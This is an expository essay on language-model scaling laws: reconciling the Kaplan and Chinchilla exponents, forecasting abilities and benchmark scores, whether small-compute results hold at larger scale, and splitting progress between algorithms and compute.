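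Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the gap to how parameters were counted. When they left the embedding parameters out of Chinchilla's formula and restricted it to models as small as Kaplan's, the exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding parameters. The two papers weigh the causes differently, but both found that the counting mattered and that the learning-rate decay schedule mostly did not. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still attributes the gap to Kaplan's use of unfinished training runs, which is hard to reconcile with either set of experiments.

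A re-analysis by Epoch AI corrected errors in how Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted the Chinchilla formula, which noticeably changed its constants. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the Chinchilla paper was ambiguous about how many parameters its models had, with possible counts up to 15 percent apart. They repeated the fit with each count, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They also deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Adding a constant to every model's count, or distorting the counts of small and large models in opposite directions, could make the ratio drift as compute budgets grew, but only large errors overturned the result. They concluded that practitioners can still rely on the rule.

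Companies often depart from the rule that gives the lowest loss for a training budget, because it leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model is cheaper to run every time somebody uses it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

### From loss to abilities

The best-known forecast of loss was for GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the final loss matched it with high accuracy. According to the report, OpenAI made such forecasts because tuning a model of that size by trial and error is impractical.

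However, users care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide sudden changes in ability, just as steady economic growth does not reveal the inventions behind it. For example, loss fell smoothly as GPT-3 models got larger, but the smaller models could hardly do two-digit addition and the largest made no mistakes.

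In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. If they are right, a laboratory can accurately predict a larger model's loss without being able to predict which abilities the model will have.

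Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^5:

| Chance of getting each token right | Score on the whole answer |
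|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The skill in the left column improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, improvement across the GPT-3 family looked much smoother.

This convincingly explains many jumps, but it makes them only partly predictable. A sum with a wrong digit is still wrong, so a user cares about the final score, in the right-hand column. To forecast that score before the large model exists, someone has to choose a smoother measure and work out how it translates into the score. Some jumps may also be real. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Du and colleagues that ties certain abilities to thresholds in the loss.

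*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40 percent. It picks that option if the other 60 percent is spread evenly over three wrong options, but fails if a single wrong option gets 45 percent. A forecast therefore has to predict both the probability of the right answer and how the rest is divided among the wrong ones, and the loss on ordinary text contains little information about that division.

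### Forecasting test scores, 2025–2026

Researchers have since got better at predicting scores, at least over short distances. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Earlier methods had usually predicted the loss first and then converted it into a score, which let the errors of the two steps add up. Krajewski and colleagues went directly from compute C to accuracy Q with

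−log Q = A / C^α

after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. On average the forecasts missed by 2 percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

That is accurate enough to be useful, but a factor of 6.7 is smaller than some of the jumps laboratories have made. GPT-3, for example, used nearly ten times as much compute as T5. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such scores are noisy. Their method can therefore follow an ability once it has begun to appear, but can't forecast when a skill that every small model lacks will arrive, which was Wei's point.

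*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested forecasts over a longer range. It used a family of eight public models to predict how often the largest would solve mathematics problems. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included a model trained with at least about 1/100 of the target's compute. When the model had 10,000 attempts at each problem, the limit was closer to 1/30. Another method used the probability that a model assigned to a correct written solution. Its fitted constants stayed stable even with models trained on 1/100,000 of the target's compute, though its forecasts were about as accurate as those from the other methods.

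Papers from 2026 give conflicting evidence on how closely benchmark scores follow loss. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), every benchmark score followed a single curve when plotted against loss, for models of 14 to 600 million parameters and several ways of reusing data. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier findings that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, and that only a minority of scaling laws for task scores extrapolate reliably. These findings can both be true, because small models of one family, trained on similar text, are likely to differ mainly in how much they have learned, while models from different laboratories can differ in many other ways.

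Scores may be hard to predict partly because researchers look for a single formula to fit them all. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that some scores rise steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. The paper proposes training a neural network on the histories of public models to predict how a score will continue. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because the method relies on patterns in past models instead of a general law, it works only while future models resemble past ones.

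*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can change a model's scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. A forecast made from pretraining alone may therefore be wrong about the final product even if it is right about the pretrained model.

### What would settle it

Settling the disagreement over abilities would require a test like the one GPT-4 passed for loss, preferably with the forecast published before the training run. A laboratory would train small models, write down the scores it expected a large model to get on a long list of tasks, with margins of error, and later publish every miss. The large model should use at least a hundred times the compute of the largest small model, and all the models should go through the same post-training.

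The list would have to include tasks on which every small model scores at chance. If the laboratory could predict which of these the large model would learn, and roughly how well, Wei's claim would be wrong for the purpose of deciding whether to pay for the run. If it predicted the familiar tasks correctly but missed the new ones, whoever paid for a large run could still count on gains only in skills that smaller models already show.

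## Whether findings at small compute hold at large compute

A scaling law predicts how one method will perform with more compute. Algorithm-first researchers usually compare two methods on a small compute budget and assume that the better one will still be better on a large budget. This assumption had already failed for Banko and Brill in 2001, when their ranking of methods changed as they added training text.

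The better of two methods at small compute can be the worse one at large compute. In an invented example, method A has a loss of 4.0 × C^(−0.05) and method B a loss of 4.4 × C^(−0.06), where C is compute as a multiple of the small budget. Method A has the lower loss at the small budget, but method B overtakes it at about 14,000 times that compute.

| Compute C | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
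| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 100 | 3.18 | 3.34 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 | 2.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

On the small budget, B would need almost five times as much compute to match A, so a researcher would reasonably drop it. The curves cross at 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times the small budget. At a million times the small budget, A would need 2.4 times as much compute to match B. Increases like this do occur in practice. GPT-3 used about 95,000 times as much compute as the base Transformer of 2017.

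A small-scale result can also mislead because it was wrong even at the scale where researchers measured it.

### Old designs, properly tuned

By 2017 several newer designs had overtaken the LSTM on the Penn Treebank. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared it again with two of them, the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. The researchers gave every design the same number of parameters and used a program to choose the learning rate, the amounts of dropout and a few other settings. This tuning could take thousands of trials. The table gives test perplexity for networks of about 24 million parameters. Wikitext-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text about twice the size of the Penn Treebank.

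| Design | Penn Treebank, as published | Penn Treebank, retuned | Wikitext-2, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Retraining the same network from a different random start changed its score by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so even the narrow win over NAS is probably reliable. Tuning doesn't explain the whole improvement, because they also used newer techniques, such as using one table of word vectors for both input and output, which improved the score by about 5 points. On a third and larger dataset, the three designs scored nearly the same.

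*Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, also with a plain LSTM. But the Penn Treebank is a small dataset, and a year later *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reported that attempts to use such models on larger datasets had not succeeded, and tried to make them work there.

Weak baselines survived review partly because of the premium on novelty, as in research on recommender systems. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suggested that authors who want to satisfy reviewers credit a new architecture for gains that came from tuning, and gave the LSTM result as an example. An experienced colleague had told Lipton early in his doctorate that his paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers.

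### Modifying the Transformer

Researchers proposed dozens of changes to the Transformer in its first three years, but most widely used models adopted few of them. Narang, Chung and colleagues reimplemented many of these changes in one codebase at Google for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They trained each version and a baseline of 223 million parameters on the same web text, then tested them on language understanding, summarising, question answering and translation. These are some of the losses at the end of pretraining.

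| Change | Loss | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.838 | – |
| SwiGLU (one signal in a layer scales another) | 1.789 | Almost none |
| RMS normalisation (a simpler way to keep numbers in range) | 1.821 | 5% faster |
| Mixture of softmaxes (several output distributions, blended) | 1.821 | 36% slower |
| Switch Transformer (uses a small part of its parameters per token) | 1.758 | Five times the parameters |
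| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 1.863 | 12% slower |
| Lightweight convolution (replaces attention) | 1.989 | 16% faster |
| Universal Transformer (applies one layer repeatedly) | 2.053 | Nearly four times the arithmetic |

Most of the changes did not help. Those that did were mainly small adjustments, changes that added parameters or made the model slower, or changes first developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the team's implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

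"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" used the same training settings for nearly every version of the Transformer it tested. This may have put some versions at a disadvantage, since LSTMs had earlier outperformed newer designs once their settings were well tuned. The paper argues that a useful change should work without special tuning. It also reports a test of 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer. The best one lowered the loss early in training from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the standard Transformer's 2.182. This makes poor tuning a less likely explanation for the Universal Transformer's result, but other designs might still have caught up if they had been tuned.

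Three methods that did well in a comparison at 223 million parameters are still used in much larger models. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation are now standard in open models such as Llama. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that, like the Switch Transformer, uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 23.4 billion of 501.3 billion.

### When the ranking changes with size

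Some of the same researchers then varied model size in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022). They trained over 100 models, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, using ten architectures, including the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced. The table compares average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks.

| Size (parameters) | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
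|---|---|---|
| Tiny (16–19 million) | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small (60–79 million) | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base (about 220 million) | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large (0.7–1.0 billion) | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL (2.2–2.9 billion) | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer looks like the invented example, but the evidence that it falls behind as it grows is stronger than the evidence that it was ever ahead. On SQuAD, a reading test, the ordinary Transformer was ahead at every size.

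Some designs gained less from scale than the ordinary Transformer. The Performer uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute, and going from the base to the large size lowered its loss by only 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the Transformer. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, and its SuperGLUE score fell from 62.0 to 54.1 as it grew. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each architecture's loss against compute and found that the ordinary Transformer improved fastest, though it was not always the best at a given size. They advised against using a design that drastically changes attention for an expensive run.

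A fitted slope can also mislead. Tay and colleagues found a slope for the Switch Transformer that was less than half the Transformer's, but they warned that they had configured their largest Switch model badly. The low slope would have been a poor reason to give up on this type of model, which companies now train at hundreds of billions of parameters.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent tested 19 newer modifications, each in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. They first trained the unmodified model three times and found that its average score varied by about 0.2 points. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 62 percent (1 − 0.95^19). After they corrected for this, two improvements remained significant, Softpick with a gain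 of 0.9 points and HybridNorm with 0.7.

At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm broke down partway through training in all three attempts. Softpick and six other changes that had looked promising still helped, but Softpick fell from first place to sixth, and a combination of two changes rose from seventh to first. All seven gains were measured against one run of the unchanged model at that size, so an unusually poor baseline run would inflate them all. But the smallest gain was 0.9 points, over four times the variation seen at 1.2 billion parameters, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Small runs seem more useful for telling whether a change helps than for telling which of several good changes is best.

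Judging by loss alone would have missed some of the failures. A version called Sigmoid Attention had a loss only 2.4 percent above the baseline's but scored 16 points lower on the benchmarks.

Some gains shrink at larger scale without reversing. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The standard optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam, and the inventors of its rivals had reported training models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. When the researchers carefully tuned both AdamW and its rivals, the best rivals were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Other gains grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines improvements whose benefit changes with compute.

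### Small models are harder to tune

If poor tuning causes much of the trouble, small experiments may be more trustworthy than their record suggests. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Small-Scale Experiments*, using models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. They chose combinations of training settings at random and measured what share came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. The share was 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters and 28.1 percent at 134 million. Trying four random combinations therefore gives about a 28 percent chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73 percent chance with the larger one.

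This makes a small-compute comparison with little tuning especially risky. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 settings they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. Their smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so a university group could run hundreds of trials.

They also returned to a question that had taken the field years to settle, whether a Transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each block of calculation. Their small models correctly indicated that normalising before works better as models grow, although the researchers already knew the answer. They also found that small errors build up in extrapolations of the exact loss, so they recommend using small runs more to understand how a method behaves than to forecast its loss.

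### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

In ordinary networks, the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) that work best for a small model often work badly for a large one. This matters because hundreds of trials are unaffordable on a model that costs millions of dollars to train, so researchers would like to tune a small model and copy its settings. In one test in *Tensor Programs V* (Yang et al., 2022), the best learning rate changed about tenfold when the network became 32 times wider, and the large network trained very poorly at the small network's best rate.

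Each unit in a network adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. If n signals are random and independent, their sum grows like √n, and the usual starting weights are small enough to cancel this growth. But an update pushes many of the signals in the same direction, which makes their sum grow like n, so a single update to a very wide network can change the output far too much. Lowering the learning rate everywhere prevents this, but then other parts, such as the table of word vectors, learn too slowly.

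Yang and colleagues instead scale each layer separately. With the Adam optimizer, they reduce the learning rates of the middle and output layers in proportion to 1/width and keep the input layer's the same. They also give the output layer smaller initial weights. In attention, they divide the scores by d, rather than by √d as Vaswani and colleagues had. Dividing by √d suits random queries and keys, but training correlates them, so their dot product grows in proportion to d. With these changes, the best settings barely change as the network widens. An engineer can then tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one, a procedure called μTransfer.

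"Tensor Programs V" tested rules for carrying training settings from a small model to a large one. Settings tuned on a model of 40 million parameters were used to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and the tuning used 7 percent as much compute as the main run. The result beat OpenAI's published 6.7-billion-parameter model on most tests and was comparable to one twice the size. The paper reports flaws in this comparison. Its model used a newer way of encoding word positions and more precise arithmetic, so some of the gain may have come from those. It also did worse than OpenAI's model on LAMBADA with examples in the prompt. A cleaner test, on a translation model, compared copying settings from a small model with tuning the large model directly, using the same compute for tuning. The median score was 35.33 BLEU with copied settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. Training failed when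 settings were copied without the scaling rules.

μTransfer has limits. Settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, don't carry over, because the right amount depends on the data as well as the model. The method also shows how to train a given design at a larger size, not which of two designs will win there. It does make that second comparison fairer, because both designs can start the large run with good settings.

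### Studying scale on a small budget

Studying how a method scales doesn't require a large budget. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021), working alone, used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of a board. Each network trained on one consumer graphics card, and the whole set took about 500 GPU-hours. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 operations, about a quarter of the total used to train AlexNet.

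Hex suited the purpose because its board can be made larger as the model grows. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured his players against an existing program that plays perfectly at those sizes. On every board, playing strength rose with compute in the same way until it reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of the time, and each extra row and column raised the compute needed for perfect play sevenfold. Curves fitted to the small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved quickly as he included more board sizes in the fit.

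At Jared Kaplan's suggestion, he also measured the tradeoff between training and search during a game. A network trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search per move.

Hex has simple rules and unlimited practice data, so language models could easily have scaled differently. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. Jones tested one method at many sizes, but a researcher with a single graphics card could use the same approach to compare two methods.

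### Ladders of model sizes

Laboratories now test a new idea on a series of models, each trained with several times more compute than the last. At each level of compute, they train one model with the standard recipe and one with the change. They then fit a curve to each recipe's results and compare the curves. They try the idea at larger scale only if its advantage holds or grows as compute increases.

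A ladder could show that method B from the invented example would win at larger budgets. With rungs at 1, 10 and 100 times the small budget, B has the higher loss on all three, but the gap narrows from 0.40 to 0.27 to 0.16, and the fitted curves cross at 14,000 times the small budget. However, a 1 percent error in B's loss on the top rung would move the predicted crossing to about 3,000 or about 150,000 times, depending on the direction of the error. Careful tuning and repeated runs therefore matter even more than in a comparison at one size.

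The most striking recent result from this approach comes from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) reports a recipe over ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). According to Magic, one run matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. That run cost around $500,000 and used half as much compute as GPT-3. A second run, with ten times the compute of the first, beat all the open models in the comparison.

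Magic tests a change by training three models across a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at full size. Every few weeks it also tests the combined recipe at a tenth of full size. The company found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones, and that it could remove some features common to most language models without harm. It credits its total gain to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiply. If 25 changes each gave a separate 10 percent gain, the total would be nearly elevenfold.

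The size of the advantage depends on the test. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47-fold on private code and 15-fold on worked mathematics problems. Magic also chose training data that favoured code and AI research over subjects such as local news, so part of the gain reflects that choice. Models with equal loss can also differ in how well they solve problems. After brief reinforcement learning, the $500,000 model solved 31 percent of a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has probably had far more of that training, solved 65 percent. The larger Magic model solved 72 percent.

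Both scaling-first and algorithm-first researchers can cite this result. Magic improved its method through many trials that used little compute, as algorithm-first researchers recommend, but it kept only the gains that seemed likely to last or grow with scale.

### How often small wins survive

The closest thing to a published estimate of how often small-compute findings hold at larger compute is for training data, not algorithms. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 collections of training text, using models of up to 1 billion parameters and three random starts for each. In about 80 percent of pairwise comparisons, the collection that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

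When most ideas are bad, even a fairly accurate small test can pass more bad ideas than good ones. If 10 ideas in 100 would help at large scale, and a small test judges each idea correctly 80 percent of the time, it passes 8 of the good ideas and 18 of the 90 others. Fewer than a third of the ideas that pass would help at large scale. A second, equally accurate test at the next larger scale would raise that share to nearly two-thirds, provided its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first.

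Companies could partly measure how a method's gains depend on scale, using runs they may already have. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks them to publish how well their new methods do with the previous year's compute. In his made-up example, a 2026 recipe is three to four times as efficient as the 2025 one at 2026 scale, but only 2.5 times as efficient at 2025 scale. The difference is the part of the gain that depends on the larger run. Davidson wants this figure to help judge whether AI progress could speed up sharply without more hardware, but it would also show how much small tests understate the gain from a good idea.

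To measure how often individual ideas survive the move to large compute, a laboratory would have to list its ideas in advance, tune the old and new recipes equally, repeat the runs, and publish the results at every scale, including the failures. It would also have to train some of the small-scale losers at full size. Laboratories normally scale up only the winners, so their records can show how many of those later failed, but not how many of the discarded ideas would have won at full size. Zhao and colleagues did take two clear failures from 1.2 billion parameters up to 3 billion, and both failed again, but that is only two ideas, and the larger models used just two and a half times as much compute.

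## How much progress came from compute and how much from algorithms

Magic matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, a result that compares two training recipes at one point in time. Other researchers have tried to add up such savings over a decade to find out how much of the progress since AlexNet came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

### Effective compute

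If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency is three times as high. Effective compute combines this with the size of the run:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the amount of compute an older method would have needed to match a newer method's result. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Researchers usually divide the credit using logarithms, because log 12 = log 4 + log 3. Compute's share is log 4 / log 12, or about 56 percent, which leaves 44 percent for algorithms.

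Compute is fairly easy to measure. Algorithmic efficiency is harder, and most estimates treat it as whatever improvement the growth in compute can't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate productivity the same way. The weakness of this method is that it also counts any other improvement, such as better training text, as algorithmic progress.

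### Image classifiers, 2012–2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by holding performance fixed and measuring the compute needed to reach it. Both worked at OpenAI, and Brown was also first author on the GPT-3 paper. Using mostly public code, they counted the operations that image networks published since 2012 needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, while chips following Moore's law would have improved 11-fold over the same seven years.

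The figure depends on some small choices. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Adjusting how the learning rate fell during training often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Efficiency also improved at different rates on other tasks. In translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier.

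Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to 2018, which gave a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounted for about 80 percent of that increase. They considered this part of their paper speculative and thought it probably understated the contribution of algorithms. Their method starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet saved compared with older programs. They guessed that scaling up DQN, the Atari program, to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used.

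### Language models, 2012–2023

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues made a similar estimate for language models. Retraining hundreds of old models would have been very expensive, so they collected more than 200 published results on the Penn Treebank and WikiText from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law with an extra term that let each parameter and each token of text become more useful over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, so efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, or about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

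Over the whole period, algorithmic improvements produced a gain of about 22,000-fold, while training compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. On those figures, compute accounts for 62 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Statistical fits to other people's results have trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms when both improve together. Whitfill argued in 2025 that models with more compute also tended to use more efficient methods, and that correcting for this could shrink the estimated gain from algorithms about tenfold.

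### Running the old methods again

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested the 22,000-fold figure by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They built a small modern Transformer, reversed later inventions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

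They couldn't properly test some other advances, so they took estimates from the literature: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models such as the Switch Transformer, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brought the total to 76-fold, still a factor of 290 below 22,000.

Their explanation for most of the shortfall is that they had measured at a small scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each, with compute C in operations:

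LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss they assumed no model could remove. Because the Transformer's loss falls faster with compute, each tenfold increase in its compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At 2017 compute budgets, the advantage was about 77-fold. The table extends the calculation to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

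| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352-fold |
| Splitting compute between size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total, measured in logarithms. At 10^16 operations, the same eleven years of inventions might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives in a decade. A university group with a small budget therefore gained far less from new algorithms than a large laboratory did.

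The total is very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the extrapolation reaches tens of thousands of times beyond the largest run. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes Ho's figure. The comparison may also underrate LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, and Melis and colleagues had shown how much an LSTM can gain from tuning. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and Kaplan's group had found that LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens, so longer passages would probably have widened the gap between the two designs.

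The finding that most of the measured gain depends on scale held up in every check. As a result, even the rate of progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. For example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, all built the same way, appears to become 63 percent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but stays about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

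### Faster estimates from 2025

The earlier studies measured pretraining, but much recent work has gone into what happens after it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, measured what finished models can do. No single benchmark can track ability over several years, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near the top. The researchers therefore used models tested on several benchmarks to link the tests, and placed every model's ability and every test's difficulty on one scale. They then combined this scale with estimates of training compute and found, according to Epoch AI's summary, that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

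That is about twice the yearly rate in Ho's 2024 paper. Post-training probably explains part of the difference. In a separate 2025 estimate, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, Ho and Berg equated the move to reasoning models with a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Reasoning models also take more compute to run, which an efficiency figure based on training compute doesn't include.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a much higher estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It fitted a line to the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A commenter on the post replied that the result depends on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next models to reach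 the same level therefore looked extraordinarily efficient. The higher figure is a poor guide to how quickly the best methods improve, but it may still be useful for estimating how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after the first model has it.

The next table presents the estimates in comparable terms. Its last column assumes that physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models.

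| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 27% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Finished language models | 6-fold | 56% |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 66–74% |

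The shares differ mostly because the studies measured different things, so the table isn't good evidence that algorithms became more important over time. But in every estimate, compute and algorithms each account for at least a quarter of the progress.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy reported that training a model to match GPT-2's average score on 22 tests now cost about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

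Much of this saving came from hardware. By Karpathy's account, OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, while his own run used eight Nvidia H100 GPUs for about three hours at about $3 per chip-hour. Chip-hours therefore fell 221-fold and the price of each one fell 2.7-fold. But an H100 has about eight times the peak speed of a TPU v3, so if both runs used their chips equally efficiently, the amount of arithmetic fell only about 28-fold. Faster and cheaper chips account for the remaining factor of about 21, or just under half of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

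The split is uncertain. In 2019 Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four TPU v3 chips, not for one chip. If OpenAI used 32 boards rather than 32 chips, the total cost would be the same, but the amount of arithmetic would have fallen about 110-fold and hardware would account for only a quarter of the saving. The non-hardware share includes gains from better training text and finer tuning as well as new algorithms.

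### Kaplan's statement of December 2026

Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws in 2020, later co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. On 4 December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

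A model at 10^26 uses about 320 times as much compute as GPT-3. Over six years, that is growth of about 2.6-fold a year, slower than the 4.1-fold in the table. If efficiency meanwhile grew sixfold a year, algorithms would account for about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan's statement therefore fits the best outside estimate for finished models, at least for the Claude models it covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the limit includes post-training but applies only to "most" models, so the largest may well have used more.

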